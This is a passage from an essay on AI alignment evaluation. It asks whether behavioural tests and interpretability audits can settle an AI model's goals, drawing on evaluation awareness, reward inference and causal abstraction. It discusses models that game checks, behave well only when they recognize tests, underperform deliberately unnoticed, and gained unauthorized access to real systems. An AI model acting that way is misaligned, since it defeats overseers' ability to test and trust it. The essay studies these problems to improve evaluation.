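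The statistician's answer is to treat retraining as a further distribution to test. Let $h_w(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$, and let $U(w,z)$ be its weights after training on data $z$. The experiments concern pairs of networks for which, at least approximately,

$$h_w(x)=h_{w'}(x)\ \text{for every } x,\qquad\text{but}\qquad h_{U(w,z)}(x)\neq h_{U(w',z)}(x)\ \text{for some } z \text{ and } x.$$

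If we count the pair $(z,x)$ as the input, the two networks differ on an untested input, which is again an OOD risk. Testers can copy a model, retrain the copy, observe its behaviour and discard it. Lee and colleagues did something similar when they retrained their models at several learning rates and looked for the rate that restored the lost skill fastest.

The statistician's answer is good, but it concedes that goals with the same complete behaviour can differ in their effect on safety if someone later changes the weights, which contradicts the dilemma as stated. The statistician therefore has to extend "behaviour" to include how the model would behave after any change that developers might make, and testing that requires access to the weights or at least the ability to retrain the model.

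Rival goals predict different results only if they come with a claim about how the system is built. Suppose the game player has separate parts for its reward and its planner, and engineers replace the planner with one that maximizes reward. The player still collects coins if the stored reward was $R$, but jumps into pits if it was $-R$. In a network without separate parts, nobody could make this replacement, so the two descriptions would not make different predictions about it.

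### Explanation and responsibility

Chomsky said that claims about a speaker's internal language are as factual as claims in chemistry, and one could say the same of claims about an AI system's goals. It would then matter which goal explains an action, even if every candidate goal predicts the action equally well.

Imagine that a model deletes a company's safety records. It may have been trying to save space and mistaken the files for duplicates, or trying to hide evidence. Investigators, and perhaps a court, would want to know which, since people usually judge deliberate harm more severely than a mistake.

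Much of this interest is in further predictions. A model that hides evidence will probably do it again in other ways, and correcting its belief about duplicates will not stop it. Two explanations that agree about all present behaviour often disagree about the effect of some change. Quine's two groups of Danish children produce the same English sentences from different grammar books, but a misprint in one book would change only that group's sentences. The point about retraining applies to explanations that differ in this way, and the statistician can give the same answer.

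If two hypotheses about a system's goal agree about its behaviour now and after every possible modification, it is disputed whether there is any further fact about which goal it has. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues against the claim that AI systems will probably scheme because schemers could have so many different goals. The essay also attacks "goal realism", the idea that a system has a real inner goal behind its behaviour. If that attack succeeds, there is no further fact. If it fails, the further fact may interest philosophers and scientists, but it makes no difference to what the system does now or after any modification.

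Responsibility is a little harder to set aside, because people act on their judgements about it. If a regulator fined developers more heavily for systems that "meant" to do harm, the choice between two goals would affect the developers even if it had no effect on the system. The statistician can suggest basing the fine on what the system did, how its developers trained it and what they knew. That seems sensible, and it removes the need to decide what the system meant. Someone who thinks blame depends on intention will feel that this avoids the question, but that disagreement is more about blame than safety.

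### Acting on an inferred goal

People also infer goals in order to help someone achieve them. An assistant that has worked out what its user wants may pursue it by means the user would never have thought of. Two goals that predict exactly the same behaviour from the user can then call for opposite actions from the assistant.

Suppose someone sets an alarm every evening to go running at six, and every morning switches it off and goes back to sleep. They may want to run but lack willpower, or they may want to sleep and set the alarm out of guilt. An assistant that controls the alarm could cancel it, leave it alone, or make it impossible to switch off. The table gives the value of each action under each hypothesis, with the present situation counted as zero.

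| Assistant's action | If the person wants to run | If the person wants to sleep | Largest possible loss compared with the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the alarm on | 10 | −10 | 14 |
| Cancel the alarm | −2 | 4 | 12 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 10 |

We could try to find out whether the person wants to run or sleep by watching how they react to a locked alarm. Suppose they curse at six and say thank you at eight. If they want to run, the curse was weakness and the thanks were sincere, whereas if they want to sleep, the curse was sincere and the thanks were polite. Both explanations can fit the new evidence if we adjust what counts as a lapse.

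To isolate this problem, the researcher Paul Christiano imagined having unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible series of observations, and asked for any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the "easy" goal inference problem because it leaves out the work of predicting people, and he thought it was still wide open. A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person. To do better, the machine needs an account of which of the person's actions are mistakes, and predicting those actions more accurately does not provide one.

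A condition that Skalse and colleagues use for learned rewards shows why the dilemma works for prediction and fails here. Write $f(p,R)=p(R)$ for the behaviour of someone with planner $p$ and reward $R$, and let $g(p,R)$ be whatever we want to compute from the inferred pair. Behaviour tells us enough if

$$f(p,R)=f(p',R')\quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(p,R)=g(p',R').$$

If we only want to predict behaviour, $g$ is the same as $f$ and the condition is trivially true. An assistant instead pursues the person's reward with a better planner $p^*$, so $g(p,R)=p^*(R)$. The maximizer of $R$ and the minimizer of $-R$ have the same $f$, but $p^*(R)$ leads to the coin and $p^*(-R)$ leads to the pit.

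Suppose developers like how an AI model behaves, infer a reward from its behaviour, and train a more capable successor to maximize that reward. Two rewards that fit the old model's behaviour equally well in every situation could produce very different successors.

One of the statistician's answers is that the ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues show that if we know how a person's choices depend on their reward, most kinds of data are enough to find the best policy in the same environment. Christiano agrees that simple models of error have been adequate for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would be adequate for designing a city or running a company.

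Another answer is to act cautiously. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes taking account of every reward that fits the data. A simple rule of this kind is to choose the action whose worst possible loss is smallest, which in the alarm example means leaving the alarm alone. The rule avoids the worst mistakes, but it doesn't help a person who really wants to run. It also needs a limited set of candidate rewards. If we assume nothing about the person's planner, every reward is a candidate by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and even doing nothing is not safe.

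The most natural statistical answer is that the assistant faces new situations for which it lacks the correct answers. That is a fair description, but the usual remedy of collecting those answers cannot help with Christiano's table. Testers could watch the assistant lock the alarm and ask the person whether it did the right thing. The table already contains everything the person would say to any such question, and the problem is how to interpret those answers.

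One could stop interpreting what people want and define it by a rule, for instance as whatever they would say they wanted after long and calm reflection. The assistant would then only have to predict what they would say, which is an ordinary statistical task. But someone has to choose how long the reflection lasts, who else takes part and what information they receive. Different choices may lead to different answers, and the behavioural record doesn't show which choice is right. The statistical view therefore has more trouble accounting for the use of inferred goals than for retraining or explanation. Another experiment could always settle a question about retraining, but here we lack a standard for what counts as a mistake.

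Knowing how the brain works might not supply that standard. Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science would more likely show that the question was badly defined. If there is a principled answer to what the human brain is optimizing, he thinks it is probably something like "reproductive success". Hardly anyone would want an assistant to pursue that for them.

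## What follows for the design of evaluations

People who evaluate an AI model before release usually have a narrower aim than Christiano's assistant. They want to know whether the model will do harm, not how to help it get what it wants. The statistical view is strongest on questions about behaviour like this one, but the two views still lead to different advice on some of an evaluator's decisions.

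| Decision | Advice on the statistical view | Advice on the in-principle view |
|---|---|---|
| More tests of the same kind, or new conditions? | New conditions, unless use will closely resemble the tests | New conditions, because goals that agree in the old ones will go on agreeing there |
| Which conditions? | Those that are common in use, or where a failure would be costly | Those where rival goals predict different actions |
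| When to stop? | When further tests would cost more than they are likely to save | When no result would change the decision, since no result will establish the goal |
| How to word the safety claim? | As a failure rate under stated conditions | As a list of the goals that the results count against |

### More tests or different tests

By the 3/n rule, a team that runs 3,000 trials in one condition without a failure can put the failure rate there below 0.1%. If it instead runs 100 trials in each of 30 conditions without a failure, it can draw the same conclusion about the average rate across all 30, but it can only put the rate in any single condition below about 3%.

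Suppose a wrong goal makes the system fail half the time in just one of the 30 conditions. The second plan will almost certainly reveal this, while the first will reveal it only if the team happened to choose that condition.

More tests of the same kind are worth even less if developers have trained the model on similar ones. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. If it did, another thousand questions from the same benchmark would mostly measure how well the models had learned to game it.

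Small changes in format matter too. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic advised developers in November 2026 that results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and on how the options are arranged. Anthropic also warned that a model may respond well to the first message of a conversation but badly by the fifth.

The two views differ slightly on which conditions to test. A statistician would start with a sample of expected use and add extra tests where a failure would be serious. Someone impressed by Kripke would start with a list of rival goals and look for situations in which they would lead to different behavior. In CoinRun, the second method quickly leads to a test with the coin moved, which a sample of ordinary levels would never include.

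A statistician who thinks philosophical underdetermination adds nothing to out-of-distribution risk can still test models in situations where rival rules disagree. Looking for such situations is already good statistical practice, because in the Ben-David bound, the pair of rules whose rate of disagreement changes most between the two settings determines the divergence. But nobody can list every rival, and Buckner's work on adversarial examples suggests that networks may rely on features people would never think to list. It is therefore worth including some random variation in the tests as well.

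### Three goals for one assistant

Suppose a programming assistant has completed 5,000 tasks. Every program passed its task's automatic check, and the users liked the results. At least three goals fit this record. The assistant may want to give users working programs, to pass the check, or to win the approval of whoever looks at its work. The goal of passing the check is a serious possibility for current models. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that present training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them.

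To separate the three goals, testers can plant a mistake in the check, so that only a faulty program passes. They can also vary whether anyone will read the program or the user will see only that it passed.

| Goal | Someone will read the program | Nobody will read the program |
|---|---|---|
| Give users programs that work | Reports the mistake | Reports the mistake |
| Pass the check | Writes the faulty program | Writes the faulty program |
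| Win approval | Reports the mistake | Writes the faulty program |

If the assistant reports the mistake when nobody will read the program, that is strong evidence against the goal of passing the check. It is evidence against the approval goal only if the assistant believed that nobody would read its work, and it may have suspected that researchers would.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the three goals start with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. An assistant that wants to help reports the mistake 90% of the time, and one that wants to pass the check reports it 5% of the time. One that wants approval reports it 10% of the time if it thinks nobody is reading, but 90% if it suspects a test. After one report, the probabilities of the three goals are as follows.

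| How often an approval-seeker would suspect a test | Help users | Pass the check | Win approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 94.7% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Half the time | 83.1% | 1.5% | 15.4% |
| Always | 74.0% | 1.4% | 24.7% |

In the last row, the approval goal is more probable than it was before the test, because the result has nearly eliminated one of the competing goals. Repeating the test a thousand times would still leave the goal of helping users three times as probable as the goal of winning approval, as it was at the start.

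The opposite result is also ambiguous, because an assistant that writes the faulty program may want the score, or it may want to help and assume that the check expresses what the user wants. To find out which, testers could tell it that the check is wrong and see whether it then writes a working program. No such test will distinguish an agent that maximizes $R$ from one that minimizes $-R$, but an evaluator who only needs to predict the assistant's behaviour can ignore that difference.

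Developers who dislike the result may train the assistant on faulty checks until it always reports them. The test then loses most of its value, since the assistant may now report faulty checks whichever of the three goals it has. Christiano warns that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Testers therefore need to hold back from training some of the situations that distinguish the goals.

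### Why evaluation awareness differs from ordinary shift

An assistant shows evaluation awareness when it behaves better because it suspects it is being tested. Running more tests that raise the same suspicion would reveal little about how it behaves otherwise, just as measuring speeds at more camera sites would reveal little about how drivers who slow down for cameras drive elsewhere.

In an ordinary distribution shift, the change between test and use has nothing to do with the testers. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin and see what the CoinRun agent did, because the agent did not respond to being watched. With evaluation awareness, the change is correlated with testing itself. Any new condition that testers try is also a test, so it may contain the sign that makes the system behave well.

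Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it doesn't recognize as tests, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, its failure rate in testing is 0.1%, and 3,000 tests have a 95% chance of revealing a failure. If it recognizes 99% of them, that chance falls to 26%. In general, if the model recognizes a share $a$ of tests, $n$ tests are only about as likely to reveal a failure as $n(1-a)$ tests that it cannot recognize, and testers rarely know $a$.

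A model that behaves differently when it detects a test still poses an out-of-distribution risk, because its complete behaviour would include its responses to inputs with no sign of a test. If testers replay an exact copy of an input from real use, a network with fixed weights cannot process the copy differently from the original. But testers can replay only situations that have already occurred, so they cannot use this method to test a model's first opportunity to seize power in advance.

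### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes this problem precise. An evaluation regime $E$ is a finite testing procedure, which lets testers observe a finite set $H_E$ of interaction histories. A hypothesis $\theta$ about the model specifies a policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid h,z)$, the probability of each action $a$ after a history $h$ and a signal $z$. The model is evaluation-aware if its policy depends on a signal $Z$ for which

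$$I(Z;E)>0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing gives no information about the other.

This definition is so broad that a model that gives short answers to short questions counts as evaluation-aware if test questions happen to be shorter than real ones. Santos-Grueiro therefore distinguishes two kinds of dependence, which look the same inside the test. Dependence is incidental if the model merely relies on some regularity of the tests, which is a classical OOD failure, and strategic if the model uses signs of testing to pursue different objectives in different contexts.

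The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Testers observe behaviour only on the finite set $H_E$.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include policies that can depend on the signal.
3. Two of these hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, produce the same behaviour on all of $H_E$ and different behaviour elsewhere.

No behavioural test using $E$ can distinguish $\theta$ from $\theta'$, because both hypotheses give every history in $H_E$ the same probability. They therefore also give the same probability to any set of results the testers could collect.

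The theorem depends almost entirely on its third assumption, that the hypothesis space is rich enough to include rules that agree on every test and differ afterwards. Santos-Grueiro thinks this is realistic for large language models, unless some inductive bias or other constraint fixes what a model does outside the tests. With a narrower class of rules, the theorem would not apply, just as the grue problem disappears for a learner that can only consider "all green" and "all blue".

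In one of the paper's examples, simulated agents cross a grid with deadly lava and a bridge. Guardrails surround the bridge in every test layout but in only half the deployment layouts. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes the safe path only where it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut.

| Failure rate over 100,000 runs | In tests | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
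| Takes shortcuts without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Removing the guardrails from a few test layouts would have exposed the second agent at once, but only testers who suspected that the guardrails mattered would think to do this. Santos-Grueiro describes a third agent whose dependence on guardrails is incidental: it needs them to find its way and blunders into the lava without them. Testers could distinguish it from the strategic agent by removing the guardrails and giving some other sign of a test. A strategic agent that recognized the new sign should return to the safe path, whereas an agent that steers by guardrails should still be lost.

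Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model to switch between two harmless responses depending on whether it was told in its instructions that it was being tested, which shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a policy.

### A case of grue with a particular cause

Logically, the theorem is a case of Goodman's grue, with the tested histories in place of the emeralds examined before $t$. Its proof doesn't depend on the signal being about testing. Like Goodman's argument, the theorem shows that a rival exists but gives no reason to think it probable.

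Evaluation awareness has a plausible cause, which is an empirical reason to give "behaves well when tested" a higher starting probability than most grue-like rules. Developers reward a model according to the behaviour they can observe, and a capable model may be able to tell when they are likely to be observing. By contrast, few people would worry about a model that behaves well until next Tuesday, because nothing in training would favour that rule.

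This rival, a rule that responds to signs of testing, is also harder to test for than a rule that switches on a certain date, because a model that follows it can keep passing tests as long as testers leave such signs. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model does this and how well it recognizes tests.

Santos-Grueiro gives a limit that helps with the second question. Let $V$ be the total variation between a model's behaviour in tests and its behaviour in use, and let $R$ record which of the two it is in. If $Z$ is everything the model can observe, and tests and real use are equally likely, then

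$$V\le\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}.$$

If a model can distinguish tests from real use only by a cue that is right 60% of the time, the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most about 20 percentage points. If the cue is right 51% of the time, the limit is 2 points. Making tests more realistic therefore limits how much a model's behavior in use can differ from its behavior in tests. But 2 points is still a very large difference if the action is catastrophic, and lowering the limit to 0.1 points would require tests in which the cue is right no more than 50.05% of the time.

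Testers can train a classifier to tell their tests from real use, which gives a rough estimate of how much evidence the model has for recognizing a test. The same method estimates the divergence between old and new email. In this respect, evaluation awareness fits well into OOD theory.

### Evidence about current models

Evaluators and developers took the problem seriously in 2026. In March, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement with the report was that evaluation awareness might weaken its assessment of the model's alignment (METR 2026). In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

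These are judgements, not measured rates. A rate would be hard to interpret because the easiest one to measure is how often a model mentions a test in its visible reasoning, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. A related check on Claude Opus 4.6 had the same problem. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had a model search 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities for signs of deliberate underperformance. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to underperform on purpose without ever saying so in its reasoning, but thezvi doubted that this would stay true when it mattered most.

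The strength of such a check depends almost entirely on that assumption. Suppose a model underperformed in every transcript. If it admitted this in 1% of them, a sample of 1,000 transcripts would almost certainly include an admission. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance would be 63%, and if the model never admitted underperforming, the check would find nothing.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four accidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems after being wrongly told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set that the first search had missed. A broader scan of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse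 severity.

We cannot turn these figures into a failure rate, because most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything real. The access alone also doesn't show what Claude was trying to do. A model that would never knowingly attack a real system might break into one because it believed its instructions and took the target to be simulated. A model that cared only about completing the exercise would also break in. Each model's behavior after it saw signs that the target was real would be more informative.

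The question of goals had political consequences. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. The list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the misconfiguration explained such incidents better than misaligned goals did. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

### When to stop testing

On the statistical view, testers should stop when the expense and delay of another round would outweigh the harm from the mistakes it is likely to prevent. Someone who holds the in-principle view can agree, as long as nobody treats the final round as proof of the system's goal. The two views give different advice only if an evaluator requires developers to establish a system's goal before release. On the in-principle view, no amount of testing will meet that requirement, so the evaluator would have to forbid every release or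 find another basis for allowing some.

METR's review of the August risk report is an example of another basis. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

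An argument from limited capabilities largely avoids the problem of underdetermination, because a catastrophe of this kind requires both a bad goal and the ability to act on it. If a model with a bad goal would succeed 0.1% of the time, the risk is at most 0.1%, however likely the model is to have such a goal. If a later model would succeed 20% of the time, doubt about its goal makes a large difference to the decision, since a 10% chance of a bad goal means a 2% risk and a 50% chance means a 10% risk.

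Testers also have to infer capabilities from behaviour, and a model may hide an ability, although it cannot fake one. Anthropic's argument therefore starts with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the report acknowledges that this claim could be wrong. So evaluation awareness can still weaken the argument from limited capabilities, even though that argument does not require knowing which goal a model has.

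An evaluation's conclusions may become outdated quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI research by AI systems, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale.

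A single evaluation before release is therefore not enough. METR tried an alternative in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a June progress report, METR (2026) judged that periodic assessments of a whole company looked more promising than one assessment at each release. Both views support periodic assessment, since evidence about last month's model may not apply to its retrained successor.

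### How to word a safety claim

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) shows one cautious way to word a conclusion. It concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. This claim is about what particular models would do, so later events could show it to be too optimistic.

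The August 2026 report goes further, claiming that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the details of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. It thinks each argument alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

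Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the odds of misalignment start even, and each argument divides them by 4. Four independent arguments reduce the probability of misalignment to about 0.4%. But suppose two of them rely on good behaviour in tests, and a misaligned model would have recognized the tests and behaved equally well. Those two would leave the odds unchanged, and the probability would be about 6%. A claim should therefore state any assumption that several of its supporting arguments share.

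An evaluation report should also describe the tests. In November, Anthropic advised developers to report statistical uncertainty and document their test settings so that others can reproduce the results. Santos-Grueiro argues that passing a test supports only the claim that the model is one of the policies that comply under that procedure.

Both sides could accept the following statement about the programming assistant. In 3,000 tasks drawn from customers' requests, each with a mistake planted in its check, the assistant never wrote the faulty program. If it did not recognize that it was being tested, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tasks is below 0.1%. The results are strong evidence against the assistant having the goal of passing checks, but they do not show whether it aims to help users or to win the approval of anyone who might be reading.

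The two sides would disagree about whether to add that the assistant wants to help its users. A statistician could accept the claim as shorthand for a prediction about untested situations, and would then ask how probable the prediction is. Someone who holds the in-principle view would leave the claim out, however many tests the assistant had passed.

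## What follows for interpretability audits

A tester who cannot tell from behaviour whether the programming assistant's goal is to help users or to win approval could try looking inside it. In an interpretability audit, researchers examine a model's weights and internal activity to learn how it produces its outputs and whether it has goals or habits that its developers did not intend. Many of their methods come from mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour, and points out that developers specify a model's learning process without specifying what it learns.

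Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers only behaviour, so internal evidence might still settle questions that behaviour leaves open. But weights and activations are just numbers until someone decides what they represent, and they can be interpreted in many ways.

### Circuits and causal abstraction

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into an algorithm and the *circuit* where it runs. A circuit is a part of the network that includes at least one path of connections from inputs to outputs. A *mapping* translates the activity of neurons into the values of the algorithm's variables. Under one mapping, for instance, activity above 0.5 in a certain neuron might count as "yes".

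An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if, under some mapping, changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding changes inside the network. The XOR function outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false.

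Suppose an auditor thinks that a particular neuron records whether both inputs are 1. The auditor runs the network with both inputs set to 1 and copies that neuron's activity. They then run it on 1 and 0, for which the right answer is 1, but paste in the copied activity. If the algorithm wrongly took both inputs to be 1, it would answer 0, so the network should now answer 0 too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. A score of 100% is the usual sign that the network carries out the algorithm.

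A network could also compute XOR by checking for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and answering 1 if either is true. The intermediate steps are different. After its first step, the earlier algorithm treats the inputs 1, 0 and 0, 1 alike, whereas this one treats 0, 0 and 1, 1 alike. An auditor might hope that swapping activity would show which algorithm a network uses.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

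Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR perfectly. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations that fit together. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in all, not counting those that differ only by swapping the labels 0 and 1.

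They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for each. They found 159 minimal mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So the standard test did not show which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was implemented.

In further experiments, the number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers searched only the sparser circuits. Every network had more than one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because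 the network had less spare capacity, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant beyond four operations.

Further ordinary tests would not help here. Apart from a little random noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, and the researchers knew what the network did with all of them. They also had its weights and could change any part of its activity.

Some of these explanations may be compatible, however, since a network could contain two circuits that are each enough to produce its answers. Running a circuit alone shows that it could do the job, but not that the intact network relies on it. To find out, an auditor could disable the circuit and see whether the answers change. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards of this kind, under which an explanation must also account for the parts it leaves out. Such standards would probably rule out some of the 45,543 interpretations,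 though nobody has shown that they would leave only one. Choosing the simplest explanations did not leave only one either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation.

An auditor also may not need a unique explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Either can be used to send a probe to Mars. Similarly, an auditor who wants to predict and control a network can use any of the explanations that make the same predictions about every intervention.

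Large language models differ from these toy networks in design and training, and nobody can count the circuits in a large model. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Work on language models has run into a similar problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the concepts in the same model reported different results, and a feature labelled "God" could respond to text with no logical connection to religion.

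### Why unrestricted mappings can match anything

Most researchers who use causal abstraction allow only linear mappings, in which each variable of the algorithm corresponds to certain directions in a layer's activity. The definition doesn't require this restriction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that without it, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task.

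The theorem's main assumption is that every input produces a different pattern of activity in each layer. A complicated enough mapping can then identify the input from the pattern and assign the intermediate value the algorithm would have computed from that input. If the auditor changes that value, the mapping can translate the new value into a pattern that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, as long as some pattern in that layer leads to each possible answer. The network therefore passes every swap, even if nothing in it resembles the algorithm's steps. The theorem also requires that the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can, and that the network is big enough to fit the algorithm.

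This proves only that a suitable mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such mappings. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named.

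With a non-linear mapping, randomly initialised models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. These untrained models could not do the task, so the solution must have come from training the mapping. With linear mappings, interchange intervention accuracy for the largest model rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, and came close to perfect only at the end. But linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also contribute part of the solution.

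A smaller experiment shows how an auditor could be misled about where in a network a computation happens. Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network on a task about pairs of objects. Linear mappings worked much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggested that the network made its comparisons early. With non-linear mappings, the scores for the same algorithms were nearly perfect in every layer, so they no longer indicated where the comparisons happened.

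Auditors who use only linear mappings could miss some information, because Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some of it non-linearly. They call the choice between linear and more complex mappings a dilemma, because they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for a better match.

The learned mappings did fail one test. Their accuracy was low on sentences with names that had not appeared in their training data.

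### Putnam's argument and a reply to it

Philosophers reached a similar conclusion about computers decades earlier. Hilary Putnam had once favoured a simple theory on which a physical system runs a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states so that the two change in step. In 1988 he argued that this theory makes it trivial to say that a system runs a program. Suppose a rock passes through four slightly different physical states in four seconds, and a program alternates between states A and B. If we map the rock's first and third states to A and its second and fourth to B, the rock counts as running the program. With suitable mappings, it also counts as running any other four-step program.

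The usual reply to Putnam's argument is that the rock has no parts that correspond to the parts of a program, and would not have responded as the program would to a different input. The mappings that Sutter and colleagues study meet requirements of this kind, since they pass tests in which researchers change the inputs and the intermediate values. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) therefore treats the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument.

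They give an example of an odd mapping. In one task, a system sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. System M compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. System M* compares the first pair and separately works out the final answer from all four objects at once. Nothing in M* compares the second pair alone. But we can define "the second pair matches" as "the result for the first pair agrees with the final answer". This is true exactly when the second pair matches, so M* implements M under this translation.

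The two sets of variables are symmetrical in the same way as "green" and "grue". In M, the final answer is "yes" if the results for the two pairs agree. In M*, the second pair counts as matching if the result for the first pair agrees with the final answer. The formulas have the same form, so neither description is formally simpler than the other.

M and M* do respond differently to tampering. If we force the first comparison to give the wrong result, M's answer flips but M*'s does not, because M* never uses that comparison. To get the effect the translation predicts, we would have to rewire M* to work out its answer from the second pair alone. An auditor who had decided beforehand to change only the values of parts, not the wiring, would therefore find that M* does not implement M. No such test was available for Goodman's emeralds before time $t$.

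Geiger and colleagues accept that M* implements M in a minimal sense, because the translation lets a researcher control M* in terms of M's variables, but they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. We nearly always want an explanation to help us predict what we have not yet observed, such as how the system will handle new inputs or what it will do after more training. If a child succeeds with shapes and faces because she follows M, and she can also tell up from down, we would expect her to succeed with pairs of arrows, since only the objects have changed. A mapping contrived to fit past observations gives us no reason to expect this.

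Geiger and colleagues report some evidence that the better sort of explanation exists. In one set of experiments, researchers used linear mappings to locate the variables a language model relied on to decide whether a price lay between two others. Locating these variables helped them predict how well the model would perform when the question gave the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

The reply makes triviality much less worrying for anyone who wants predictions, and it fits well with the fact that Sutter and colleagues' mapping failed on new names. It also supports the statistical view, because its test of an explanation is success on new cases. Explanations then face OOD risk themselves, since one that predicts behaviour in lira may fail for a currency nobody tried. Two explanations that keep making the same predictions will also stay tied. Geiger and colleagues can accept such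 a tie, because they think good explanations depend partly on what people want to know, but someone who thinks there is a single fact about a system's real goal will want a different answer.

Internal evidence may also help with Kripke's problem about errors. Geiger and colleagues suggest that if a network follows M except on one pair of inputs, M may still describe it better than a variant with an exception for that pair, provided that the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it. An auditor could look for this tendency. Finding it would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, but it would help predict what further training will do.

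### Whether internal evidence is only more finite evidence

Arvan argues that researchers can observe a model's outputs and internal activity in only a tiny share of the situations it might face. This is correct about internal activity. If certain neurons become active only when a model has real power over people, recordings from earlier tests will show nothing unusual in those neurons.

Unlike test results, which only sample a model's behavior, the weights determine the model's output for any given input, or the probability of each possible output if the model chooses its words partly at random. The rules "tell the truth" and "tell the truth until January 1, 2027" may both fit every test so far, but they differ for later dates, so no single set of weights can implement both.

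A tiny example shows how weights can limit outputs that nobody has tested. Suppose a network takes two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 and computes

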